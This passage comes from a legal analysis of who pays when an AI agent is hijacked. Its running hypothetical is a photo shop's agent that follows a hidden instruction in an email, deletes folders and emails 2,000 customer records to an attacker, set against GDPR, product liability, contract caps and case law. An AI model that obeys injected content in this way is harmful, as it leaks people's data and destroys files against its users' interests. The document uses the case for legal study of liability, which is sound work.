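The customers' deleted pictures seem similar to the parent's, but the shop held them and made money from them. Article 6 excludes data "used for professional purposes" without specifying whose use counts. No court has ruled on the point.

The vendor would argue that a photo shop uses its customers' pictures professionally whenever it stores or prints them. Any professional use is enough to exclude data, so it would not matter that the customers took the pictures for themselves.

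The customers would compare the pictures to a coat at the dry cleaner's, which is still private clothing while a business handles it. They could also argue that, because businesses run most online storage, the vendor's reading would limit the entry to little more than files on people's own devices, even though Recital 13 brings cloud software within the directive. The customers seem to have the better argument, because the directive aims to protect natural persons and Recital 20 concerns what the victim can retrieve.

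A wedding photographer's portfolio is professional on either reading, but a family portrait that the shop also displayed in its window, with permission, would be harder to classify because it has had both kinds of use. It could also be unclear who must prove the use. The Institute requires the defendant to show that property was used only professionally, but Article 6 makes private use part of the definition of the data it covers, so a court might expect the customers to prove private use.

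### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills part of the gap. Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for financial or other harm caused by a breach of the regulation, and the product liability directive does not affect that right. The GDPR requires businesses to protect personal data against accidental loss and destruction as well as leaks. Customers whose deleted pictures identify them could therefore claim from the shop even if a court decided that the pictures were professional data.

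Article 82 claims are against a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applied these roles to AI agents in guidance published in February 2026. A business that uses an agent in its own work remains the controller. Another company that provides the agent as a service and handles customers' data through it is a processor, and so are outside services that receive personal data as part of the same task. The AEPD also treats an agent's level of autonomy as the controller's design decision, so the photo shop could not blame the agent for having worked unattended.

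Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* describes an AI agent as a technical means, not a legal actor. It also reports that the Dutch authority warned the same month that organisations using highly autonomous agents remain fully accountable for the risks.

The photo shop is therefore the controller. If the agent runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor is a processor, and a model developer that receives the customers' emails is probably one too. A processor is liable only if it breached a duty that the GDPR places on processors, such as keeping data secure, or acted outside the controller's instructions. The customers could try both grounds, since the shop never told the agent to send out its customer list. The vendor would answer that it had not acted, because a stranger had tricked its software. No court has decided whether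 a processor acts outside the controller's instructions when its software follows an injected instruction.

If the shop installs the agent and a downloaded model on its own computer, the vendor never handles the data, so it is not a processor and the customers have no GDPR claim against it for the leak. The product liability directive does not cover the leak either. The customers could still sue the shop. The GDPR does not apply to a private person who runs an agent for purely household purposes, so friends whose addresses leaked from the mailbox could not use Article 82 to claim compensation from that person.

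### Who has to prove that security was good enough?

In July 2019 the media reported that attackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data about millions of people was on the internet. Many of them sued, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how Article 82 applied. *Cybercrime* (2023), its press release on case C-340/21, lists the answers. A leak does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, and national courts must examine the actual measures, but the controller has to prove that they were appropriate. A controller may have to pay even when criminals caused the leak, unless it proves that it is "in no way responsible" for the damage.

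Unlike a defendant in an American negligence case, the shop would therefore have to justify its arrangements, and blaming a criminal would not be enough. In *juris* (2024), the Court also held that a company cannot escape liability just by showing that someone working under its authority ignored its instructions. The same would probably apply to an agent that ignored the shop's instructions.

The shop could still win, because the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, not security that never fails. A shop that had blocked bulk exports and checked its vendor's test results might persuade a court that one unusual email did not show that its security was inadequate. The photo shop would have a hard time doing so, because its agent could send out all 2,000 records without anyone's approval.

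A German case shows that a controller can be responsible for data that its former processor failed to delete. A music streaming service ended its contract with a processor in December 2019. The processor had emailed the day before to promise that it would delete the data, but it moved the data to a test environment instead. By November 2022, hackers were selling users' names and email addresses on the darknet. In November 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held the service responsible because it had relied on the email and never obtained confirmation of the deletion. The court sent the case back to a court in Dresden.

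In *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026), Clyde & Co criticises the German court's ruling for not examining whether the processor's security was adequate, which the firm thinks the Bulgarian case required. If other courts follow the German one, a shop that cancels its agent without getting written confirmation that the vendor has deleted the shop's mail may be liable for a later leak.

### Is fear or loss of control damage?

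Most of the shop's customers will never suffer fraud, so the value of a GDPR claim depends largely on what else counts as damage. In the Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice held that fear of misuse alone can be non-material damage. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank employee mistakenly sent a job applicant's confidential information to an outsider. The Court held that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can count if the applicant proves them. It also held that the bank's degree of fault cannot affect the amount, because Article 82 is meant to compensate, not punish.

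The claimant still has to prove some harm. *Violation du RGPD* (Wery, 2026) describes a French case in which the bank Natixis dismissed an employee who had deliberately clicked on its fake phishing emails. An appeal court awarded the employee €5,000 because the bank had collected the evidence in breach of the GDPR, which the court thought "necessarily" caused harm. France's Cour de cassation overturned the award because a breach alone is not damage.

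Courts and lawyers disagree about whether people who lose control of their data but suffer nothing further have suffered damage. Germany's Federal Court of Justice treats the loss of control itself as damage. The law firm Clyde & Co objects that the EU's Court of Justice has described it as a possible cause of damage, and that the French, Italian and Spanish versions of its rulings support this reading. The German judges replied that it is hard to see what damage could lie between losing control and suffering concrete consequences.

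In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), a man signed up for an optician's newsletter, then demanded compensation when the optician refused to disclose his data. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in March 2026 that damage includes loss of control, provided that the claimant actually suffered it and did not bring it about. In *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU*, Allnutt and Becker (2026) read this as support for the German position. They also note that there is no minimum level of seriousness, but that a fear of misuse must be well founded. The ruling weakens Clyde & Co's earlier objection, but claimants must still prove that they actually suffered damage.

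The photo shop's customers are well placed to meet these conditions. The log shows that their records went to someone who had set out to obtain them, so the risk of misuse is not hypothetical. They would have a weaker claim if the agent had sent the list to a dead address, because the Court held in *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024) that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not justify compensation. In that case, shop staff handed a customer's papers to the wrong person and got them back within half an hour.

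### How much do courts award?

Awards for non-financial harm are mostly small, and national courts differ.

| What happened | Court | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers harvested details from Facebook profiles | German Federal Court of Justice, 2024 | About €100 suggested for loss of control alone |
| A European Commission website sent a visitor's IP address to Meta in the US | EU General Court, 2025 | €400, under the parallel rules for EU institutions |
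| Quirin Privatbank sent an applicant's information to an outsider | Darmstadt regional court, 2020 | €1,000, later removed on appeal |
| Attackers took identity and financial data from an investment firm | Munich regional court, 2021 | €2,500 at first instance |

The details in the German streaming case were no more sensitive than a list of people who order prints, so €100 is a reasonable guess for each of the shop's customers for loss of control. For all 2,000 customers, the total would be €200,000, five times what they lost to fraud, and the shop could owe both sums. Few people will go to court alone for €100, and if only one customer in ten claimed, the total for loss of control would fall to €20,000. But EU rules on representative actions let consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people, which makes the larger figure more realistic.

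Total compensation can be large when a leak affects many people. In August 2026, after a cyberattack on Latvia's Road Traffic Safety Directorate, Judge Ineta Ziemele of the Court of Justice said on television that all 1.2 million people affected had a right to compensation for moral harm, without waiting for anyone to misuse their data (Daily Baltic, *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation*, 2026). At €100 each, they would receive €120 million. Her remark is more generous than the case law, which requires each person to show that they actually suffered harm, and it is not a ruling.

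If both the shop and the vendor are responsible, the customers can claim the full amount from either, as under the product liability directive, and leave the two to divide it.

### What is left to national law?

Neither law covers the shop's own €230,000 loss, because the shop is not a person whose data leaked and its accounts are professional data. It would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on national rules about fault. Customers who want to sue the vendor of a locally installed agent over a leak can also rely only on national law, as can people whose deleted files were used both privately and for work.

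National liability rules vary widely. French law requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, and that can include purely financial loss. German law mainly protects listed interests such as health and property, so a careless vendor often owes nothing for financial loss alone. German courts have treated deleting files as damage to the disk that held them, which helps a shop that owns its computer more than one that stores its files in the cloud, on someone else's disk.

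The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive*, proposed in 2022 and since withdrawn, would have made fault-based claims easier for any type of damage and any type of victim, including companies. The Commission argued that AI's complexity and opacity could make proving who was at fault prohibitively expensive, and that victims and businesses would otherwise face 27 different national regimes.

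The proposal would have helped the photo shop less than this suggests. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* reproduces the proposal's articles. Article 3 would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence, but only about high-risk systems, and the photo shop's agent is not one. Article 4 would have let a court presume that a defendant's fault had influenced what the AI did, but only after the claimant had proved the fault. If the system was not high-risk, the court would also have had to find that causation was excessively difficult to prove.

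In an injection case, that link is often easy to prove. If the vendor carelessly left out a confirmation step before deletions, the log will show the agent deleting the folders without one. The presumption would have been more useful to a shop arguing that a better filter would have caught this particular email, which is hard to prove afterwards. But the shop would still have had to prove that the vendor chose its filter carelessly, because the proposal did not reverse that burden.

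A later stage might have mattered more. Five years after the national laws were due, the Commission would have had to consider no-fault liability and compulsory insurance for operators of certain AI systems.

Opposition in the Parliament had grown before the withdrawal. In May 2025, the internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary and wanted the lead committee to propose rejecting it, according to *AI liability directive*, a European Parliament page tracking the proposal's progress. A study for the Parliament had recommended a broader regulation on liability for software in general. The Commission said it would consider whether to present a new proposal or take another approach, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

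## Do contract terms that put the risk on the customer hold up?

The photo shop has to rely on its contract with the agent vendor to recover most of its own €230,000 loss, but that contract caps the vendor's liability at €6,000. The vendor probably accepted a similar cap when it bought access to the model. American courts usually enforce such terms between businesses. European courts are more willing to strike them out, but much depends on which country's law the parties chose in the contract.

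### The large AI companies' terms

The large AI companies make whoever uses an agent responsible for what it does. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, users decide what access and authority to give OpenAI's agents and are responsible for what the agents do and share on their behalf. Users must also provide oversight that suits the task, including by setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and communications. Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* (November 2025 version) make the customer solely responsible for configuring agents, giving them access to data, supervising them and "all actions they perform".

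Microsoft's (2025) terms for individual users of the Copilot assistant go about as far, making users "solely responsible" for the actions they request and any consequences. These terms do not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that works with Microsoft's office software. They also describe Copilot as for entertainment only, but Microsoft plans to change that line, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes*.

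None of these clauses mentions injected content, and some are open to dispute. A user could argue that an agent that emails a customer list to a thief is not acting "on your behalf", as OpenAI's terms put it, and that nobody requested the action in the sense Microsoft's terms intend. Google's wording is harder to dispute. Courts often resolve a real ambiguity against whoever drafted the contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses, include a clause meant to prevent this by treating neither side as the drafter.

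OpenAI's oversight clause may cause more trouble for the user of an unattended agent. If a shop lets an agent answer mail all night, nobody reviews the messages before they go out, and OpenAI could call that a breach of the terms.

Other clauses limit how much the customer can recover. Anthropic provides its business services "as is" and excludes consequential losses, which are indirect losses such as lost profits. Its list of excluded losses also includes data. The terms cap recovery for any remaining losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap covers negligence and strict product liability and has no stated exception for gross negligence, which is carelessness so serious that many legal systems will not let a contract excuse it.

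The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement has a similar cap but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI also promises that its services will broadly match their documentation. If it breaches its security commitments, the customer can also claim indirect losses, but only up to the cap.

Both companies also require the customer to indemnify them, which means covering the cost of claims that outsiders bring. In return, they cover claims that their services infringe someone's intellectual property, but neither offers to cover claims over leaked or deleted data.

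Individuals get less protection than businesses. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all actions the service takes for them, and warn that these may not work as intended. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) include no warranty that a user's content will be secure, or that OpenAI will not lose or alter it. Companies often launch new agent features while they are still in testing, when liability limits are lower even for businesses. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer using a feature in testing can recover no more than $1,000, and OpenAI's business agreement accepts no liability for such features.

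| Terms | Most the company will pay | Outsiders' claims that the user must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | Claims about the inputs or data of the customer and its users, and about certain prohibited uses |
| OpenAI, business | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Claims about the customer's content or applications, or use that breaches the agreement |
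| Anthropic, test features for businesses | 12 months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less | As in its business terms |
| Anthropic, individuals | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Almost any claim arising from their use |
| OpenAI, individuals | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | None, unless the user is a business |

Under Anthropic's consumer terms, a parent who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120, and the terms exclude even direct losses as far as the law allows. The photo shop's vendor is a smaller company, but if it can recover only a year's fees from its model developer, it has a strong reason to offer its own clients no more than that.

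Many of these disputes will never reach a court because Anthropic and OpenAI both require business customers to go to arbitration, a private hearing whose outcome sets no precedent. Anthropic's customers also give up class actions. Court decisions on agents may therefore remain scarce even after disputes become common.

### Caps and disclaimers in American courts

Every American state except Louisiana has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales of goods, and judges have often applied it to software. They may treat a cloud subscription as a service and apply general contract law instead, but the result is usually the same for contracts between businesses.

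Section 2-316 of the Code allows a seller to disclaim the implied warranty of merchantability, the unwritten promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. A written disclaimer must mention merchantability and be conspicuous, which is why software terms often put it in capital letters. Phrases like "as is" usually work too. Express promises are harder to disclaim. If the vendor had advertised its agent as safe to leave running overnight, the shop could call that an express warranty. The vendor would reply that the written contract replaced anything in the advertising, and a clause saying so often succeeds.

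Section 2-719 lets a buyer and seller limit what the buyer can recover and exclude consequential losses, unless the exclusion is unconscionable, meaning so one-sided that a court should not enforce it. It presumes an exclusion is unconscionable when consumer goods injure someone, but not when the loss is commercial. A limited remedy also stops applying if it fails "of its essential purpose". The usual example is a seller that promises only to repair the goods and then cannot make them work. An agent vendor that promised only to correct defects might be in that position, because nobody can fully fix a language model's vulnerability to injection. A fee cap avoids the problem, since the vendor can always pay the money.

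Even when a seller fails to make promised repairs, a clause excluding consequential losses may hold up. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1980), a small company had bought a computer system that never did most of what the seller had promised. A federal appeals court let the company recover its direct losses despite a clause limiting it to repairs, but upheld the separate exclusion of consequential losses.

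In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), the best-known case on software liability caps, Washington's Supreme Court enforced a licence term that limited the customer's recovery to the licence fee. Mortenson, a construction company, had used Timberline's program to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. A bug made the bid about $1.95 million too low, and Mortenson found out only after winning the contract. Timberline had known about the bug for months and had sent a corrected version to some customers, but not to Mortenson. The licence came with the software and appeared when the program started. The court held that its terms were part of the contract and were not unconscionable.

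Timberline's position was worse than an agent vendor's in one respect, because it knew of a fault that it had already fixed for other customers. The cap still held, so a vendor's ordinary carelessness about injection is unlikely to overturn one. The photo shop could argue that Mortenson was a large contractor used to reading contracts, while a shop with a handful of staff clicks "accept". American courts rarely excuse a business from its contract for that reason.

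*Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016) concerned a data leak. Silverpop sent marketing emails for other companies, and Leading Market had uploaded a list of about half a million addresses. After hackers broke into Silverpop's systems, Leading Market claimed the value its list had lost because it might no longer be secret. A federal appeals court applying Georgia law classed that loss as consequential because Leading Market had paid for an email service, not for safekeeping of the list. The contract excluded consequential losses.

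On the same reasoning, most of the photo shop's €230,000 would be excluded before the cap applied. The €120,000 of lost trade is almost certainly consequential loss, and the €30,000 spent on rebuilding the accounts is data loss, which Anthropic's terms mention explicitly. The shop has a better argument for recovering the €80,000 spent on investigation and notices, because a business can hardly avoid those costs after a leak, and a court might see them as the direct result of a broken security promise. The cap would reduce that claim to €6,000 if it succeeded, and otherwise the shop might recover only a refund.

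### Delta v. CrowdStrike

A liability cap is most vulnerable when the seller's conduct went well beyond ordinary carelessness. Delta Air Lines alleges this of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon security software that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and sued in a Georgia state court that October. It puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel (Stempel, 2025, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*).

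Delta and CrowdStrike's contract, from June 2022, limits each side's liability and excludes indirect and consequential losses. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025) quotes CrowdStrike's lawyer as confident that the contract caps any remaining claim in the single-digit millions of dollars. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to proceed with its claim of gross negligence against CrowdStrike. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update to everyone at once with hardly any testing, and that trying it on a single computer would have exposed the error. The judge also noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly admitted doing something "horribly wrong". Delta still has to prove its case, because the ruling applied the "indulgent standards" of a motion to dismiss, as quoted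 in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* (2025).

A claim for computer trespass also survived. Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates and CrowdStrike installed this one anyway. Trespass would seldom fit a case of injected content, because the attacker is the one who gets in without permission. It might fit a vendor that gave its agent new powers against the client's settings, for instance by switching off approvals the client had switched on.

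Delta had withdrawn its product liability claim before the ruling. The economic loss rule would probably have been an obstacle to that claim, because most of what Delta lost was revenue. The rule still matters in the case, as CRN reports that Ellerbe was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments for recovering more than the contract allows. Gross negligence is therefore Delta's main route to recovering more than the cap. Georgia's courts do not let a contract excuse a party's own gross negligence, but CrowdStrike can argue that a clause allowing Delta to recover several million dollars limits liability rather than excusing it. As far as public reports show, no court has yet decided this question.

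Delta is in much the same position as the photo shop, between its own customers and a supplier with capped liability. Ten days before Ellerbe's ruling, a federal judge held that Delta must face a proposed class action by passengers who say it unlawfully refused them full refunds. Other passengers sued CrowdStrike directly. They had no contract with it, so no cap limited their claim, but in June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the suit because federal airline deregulation law overrode it. CrowdStrike also blames the length of the disruption on Delta's old computer systems and refusal of help. The photo shop would face a similar argument if it had kept no backups.

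### Is selling an agent with a known weakness gross negligence?

Injection differs from the CrowdStrike update because testing reveals the weakness but doesn't remove it. A vendor may test its agent thoroughly, learn that 2% of attacks succeed, and still sell it.

Georgia's code defines gross negligence as a lack of the care that even an inattentive person of common sense would take. California's courts look for a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from ordinary standards. New York's highest court has described it as conduct that "smacks of intentional wrongdoing". Under any of these definitions, it would be hard to call a vendor grossly negligent merely for selling a product whose main weakness every competitor shares, especially if the vendor gave a clear warning. A vendor with a filter and test results can show that it took at least some care.

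New York's decisions about alarm companies are a better guide than most software cases, because they involve customers who paid a firm to guard against crime or fire under a contract that shielded the firm from liability if it failed to do so. In *Colnaghi v. Jewelers Protection Services* (1993), burglars entered an art gallery through a skylight that the alarm company had not wired, and the court held that this was not gross negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), however, a dispatcher ignored fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper, and the court thought a jury could find gross negligence. It reached a similar conclusion in *Abacus Federal Savings Bank v. ADT* (2012), where a burgled bank alleged that its security companies had known for weeks or months that the equipment was malfunctioning, without investigating or telling the bank.

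Supplying an agent without a confirmation step before deletions is probably no more than a poor design choice, like the unwired skylight. The *Sommer* ruling would help the photo shop more if the vendor's monitoring had flagged 2,000 records leaving overnight and its staff had ignored the alert. *Abacus* would help if the vendor had kept quiet after learning that its filter had stopped working, or that the same hidden instruction was already succeeding in other clients' mailboxes. Silence about a specific failure like these is likely to count for much more than silence about the general weakness, which everyone in the industry knows about.

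Timberline's liability cap held up even though the company had kept quiet about its bug, but Mortenson had sued for breach of warranty. A customer with similar facts today would be wise to plead gross negligence too, if only to get the vendor's internal messages.

Anthropic's business terms apply California law to customers outside Europe. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a case about a disabled girl who drowned at a city-run summer camp, California's Supreme Court held that a release signed beforehand generally cannot excuse gross negligence. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, even if the victim can still recover some of them. The 2025 ruling does not settle whether a cap on damages between businesses is enforceable in cases of gross negligence. Anthropic's limits apply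 only as far as the law permits, so the lack of a stated exception may matter less than it appears to.

### Insurers and the Blackbaud ruling

A single shop that can recover at most €6,000 has little reason to sue, but its insurer might. After the 2020 ransomware attack on the donor-records company Blackbaud, insurers paid more than $2.1 million to 97 of its clients, roughly $22,000 each. The insurers then sued Blackbaud in their clients' place (subrogation). Gross (2026) reports in *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* that the Delaware Supreme Court revived the suits on 13 February 2026.

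The lower court had thought that the insurers could not combine the clients' separate harms in one claim and had not properly alleged that Blackbaud's breach caused the losses. The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. The insurers had identified each client, the contract they shared, the common grounds for breach and the similar costs of investigating and responding. They had also alleged that Blackbaud broke several security guarantees and shifted that work to its clients.

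The ruling decides only whether the claims can proceed. An insurers' lawyer told Gross that gross negligence, liability caps and limits on consequential damages were still undecided. An insurer that sues in a client's place generally has no better rights than the client, so a valid cap applies to the insurer too.

Even when a contract caps the vendor's liability, combining many customers' claims can make a lawsuit worthwhile. Suppose the same hidden email had reached 97 shops like the photo shop, and insurers had paid each of them €80,000 for investigation and notices. Without a cap, the joint claim would be worth about €7.8 million. With a cap of €6,000 per client, it would be worth €582,000, which is still enough to pay for a lawsuit. The insurers would also need to show that the vendor had broken a promise. Blackbaud had allegedly given security guarantees, but a vendor that supplies its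 agent "as is" may have given none.

Amy Mushahwar, a lawyer Gross interviewed, warned that the nearly identical contracts and data flows that make cloud software cheap to run also make such combined claims easier. She expected that vendors might rewrite their contracts to limit liability or subrogation, and another lawyer expected insurers to examine those contracts more closely before selling cover. A shop that accepts a very low liability cap could therefore find it harder to buy insurance.

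### Limits in Europe

Under Article 15 of the EU's new product liability directive, a company cannot use a contract or national law to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. If injected content made a family's agent delete the family's pictures, the vendor would owe the €600 recovery fee even if the parents had accepted a lower liability cap. Reed Smith concludes that disclaimers for software defects and security vulnerabilities are not valid, which is true of claims under the directive but not of contract claims generally. The photo shop cannot rely on Article 15 because it is a business.

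For other losses, consumers have the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993. A term that the consumer did not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stands. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the seller performs badly. A clause excluding even direct losses would be easy to challenge. OpenAI has separate terms for individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Even if a court strikes out the clause, the consumer still needs a claim under national law.

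Protection for businesses varies by country. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a liability cap in a company's standard terms must be reasonable to be enforceable. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), faulty software from International Computers Ltd (ICL) overstated the number of people liable for a local tax, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The contract capped ICL's liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance and the council had little bargaining power. The Court of Appeal reduced the award but agreed that the cap was unreasonable.

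ICL's cap would have covered about 8% of the council's loss, while the photo shop's covers less than 3% of its own. The shop could also argue that it had no chance to negotiate. The vendor would cite *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), in which the Court of Appeal upheld a cap of about £100,000, the price of the system, against a claim for £5.5 million. That buyer was an experienced company that had negotiated over the terms and used similar ones with its own customers. A small shop that clicked through a form is more like the council than the buyer in Watford, though a small vendor with little insurance would also have a stronger argument than ICL did.

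German law is stricter. Even between businesses, standard terms generally cannot exclude liability for gross negligence. If a company carelessly breaches one of the contract's essential duties, its standard terms can limit damages only to the foreseeable loss typical of that kind of contract. A fixed cap of €6,000 would probably be invalid, because lost and leaked files are typical damage when an agent that handles files fails. German courts do not rewrite an invalid clause to save part of it, so the vendor would have no cap.

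The shop can lose these protections if the contract chooses another country's law. Anthropic's business terms apply Irish law to customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and send disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. Unlike the British Act, Irish law has no general reasonableness test for liability caps between businesses, and a German company that validly chooses Irish law for a cross-border contract usually gives up the protection of German rules on standard terms. A German shop might therefore have a stronger claim against a German vendor than that vendor would have against its model developer.

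### Outsiders' claims and indemnities

The vendor's disclaimer and cap do not limit a negligence claim by the photo shop's customers, who never accepted them. The vendor could ask the shop to add similar limits to its own conditions of sale, but in the EU those limits would be subject to the same unfairness test as any other consumer term.

An indemnity shifts the cost of a claim to another party without changing outsiders' rights. Suppose the shop's customers win €70,000 from a model developer that uses Anthropic's business terms. Under those terms, the developer's business customer, here the agent vendor, must defend the developer against outsiders' claims related to the vendor's inputs "or other data provided by Customer", and pay what a court awards. Inputs include whatever the vendor's own users submit, so the hostile email that the shop's agent passed to the model arguably counts as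 one. If it does, the vendor would have to cover the €70,000, and could pass the bill on to the shop if their contract had a matching clause.

The cap would not help the shop at that point. OpenAI and Anthropic both exempt indemnities from their caps, and a vendor that copied those terms could recover €70,000 from the shop while owing it no more than €6,000. OpenAI's indemnity also covers use that breaches the agreement, so OpenAI could argue that a customer who left an agent unwatched broke the oversight clause and must pay for the consequences.

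The indemnity Anthropic requires from business customers is narrower than Secure Agentics says. It does not cover every claim that arises from using the model's output, and it does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the agreement or violation of the law. The wording for individuals is broader. Under Microsoft's terms, a person whose Copilot leaked friends' addresses would have to cover claims against Microsoft arising from their use, although a European court might well find that term unfair.

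American courts also hesitate to make one company pay for another's carelessness unless the contract is explicit. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Daniel Construction* (1987), a site owner wanted a contractor to cover the cost of an injury to one of the contractor's workers. The Texas Supreme Court refused because the indemnity did not expressly cover the owner's own negligence. California courts have usually been reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the protected company's active negligence. The AI companies' business indemnities do not mention their own negligence, so a developer that a jury had found careless might not be able to enforce its indemnity.

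Two English cases about hired excavators show how a court may treat the shop's own losses differently from its customers'. In *Phillips Products v Hyland* (1987), a driver supplied with a hired excavator damaged the hirer's building. The contract made the hirer responsible for the driver's mistakes, but the Court of Appeal struck the clause out as an unreasonable exclusion of liability. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), another hired driver carelessly killed a man, and his widow won damages from the company that had supplied the driver. The court let that company use a similar clause to recover the money from the hirer, because the 1977 Act's rule on negligence protects victims and the widow still had her damages.

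By analogy, an English court might stop the vendor from relying on its terms against the shop's claim for its own €230,000, but still make the shop repay what the vendor had paid the shop's customers. Article 15 of the EU directive also allows this result, because it protects only the injured person, not the business that ends up paying. Germany is again an exception, because its courts generally do not allow standard terms to make a business pay when it was not at fault.

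## Who ends up paying, and could that party have prevented the loss?

The attack on the photo shop cost €300,000, and the attacker will pay none of it. How the shop and the agent vendor split that cost depends on which legal claims succeed.

| Rules | What the vendor pays for | Shop bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shop is liable to customers, and the cap holds | One year's fees | €294,000 | €6,000 |
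| The vendor also owes customers a duty of care | The fees and the customers' losses | €224,000 | Up to €76,000 |
| EU product liability and data protection law | The fees and the deleted pictures | €264,000 | €36,000 |
| The vendor is grossly negligent, and the cap falls | Anything up to the whole loss | The rest | Up to €300,000 |

These figures assume that every customer claims and collects in full, that the shop recovers the capped €6,000, and that nobody has insurance. They leave out legal costs and any compensation for fear or loss of control. They also treat the vendor and the model developer as one party, because those two will usually split the vendor's share under their own contract.

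The assumption about customers suing is the weakest, because they lost only €35 each on average. If none of them sued, they would bear the whole €70,000 themselves. Unless the vendor had been grossly negligent, the shop would then bear €224,000 and the vendor €6,000, whatever duties the vendor formally owed the customers.

### What could change the division

If the vendor owes the customers a duty of care, it would pay at most €76,000. A court might find the shop careless too and split the customers' €70,000 between the shop and the vendor. An indemnity in the shop's contract could also require the shop to reimburse the vendor for that money, and the shop would again bear €294,000. An American court may refuse to enforce the indemnity if it doesn't mention the vendor's own carelessness.

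The European figures depend on customers' pictures counting as private data while a business holds them, which no court has decided. If they count as professional data, the vendor owes nothing for them under the directive and the shop again bears €294,000. If the vendor runs the agent on its own computers and broke its own data protection duties, customers could also claim from it the €40,000 lost to fraud. The figures also assume that the cap on the vendor's liability is valid. It would probably be invalid under German law, and the shop could then claim much more of its own €230,000 loss.

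A home user's case is simpler. Suppose the agent deletes a family's pictures, which cost €600 to recover, and leaks card details that a thief uses to steal €1,000. The vendor owes the €600 regardless of its terms. The family bears the €1,000 loss unless the vendor held the data and broke data protection law, or the bank refunds the money.

The shop can claim the most by proving gross negligence, but its own fault can reduce that amount. If a jury put 40% of the blame on the shop for leaving every permission on, the vendor would pay €180,000 and the shop would bear €120,000. Many American states also bar negligence claims by anyone who is at least half to blame. In those states, the shop could still shift €153,000 to the vendor if it were 49% to blame, but at 50% it would lose its negligence claim for its own €230,000 loss, and the vendor would owe little besides half of the customers' losses.

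Small shifts in blame therefore matter a great deal, and people sometimes blame something that cannot be legally at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI, including a data loss and a leaked manuscript. More than a third assigned part of the fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked for a new division. In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the counting method, some of that blame moved to the victim or the person using the AI, rather than all of it moving to the company that offered the AI.

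The photo shop used the agent and would also be a claimant, so it could attract this misplaced blame in both roles. The participants judged short written scenarios alone, without hearing lawyers or deliberating, so a real jury might do better. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care liable for the victim's full compensation. That would protect the shop's customers, who could collect the full amount from either company, but not the shop in its own claim against the vendor.

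### Who could avoid the loss most cheaply?

Liability can prevent losses as well as compensate for them. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It can do so by placing the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. The Hand formula requires a judge to work out whether a particular precaution was worthwhile. With Calabresi's approach, the judge only has to choose the party best placed to work that out, and bearing the loss gives that party a reason to get the answer right.

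At the photo shop, different parties control different precautions.

| Precaution | Who can take it | Why that party |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist injected content | Model developer | Nobody else can retrain the model, unless it is open to download |
| Screening incoming text, limiting tools, choosing safe defaults | Agent vendor | It writes the code and can test it |
| Deciding which folders and accounts the agent can reach | Shop, within the vendor's options | It knows which tasks need which files |
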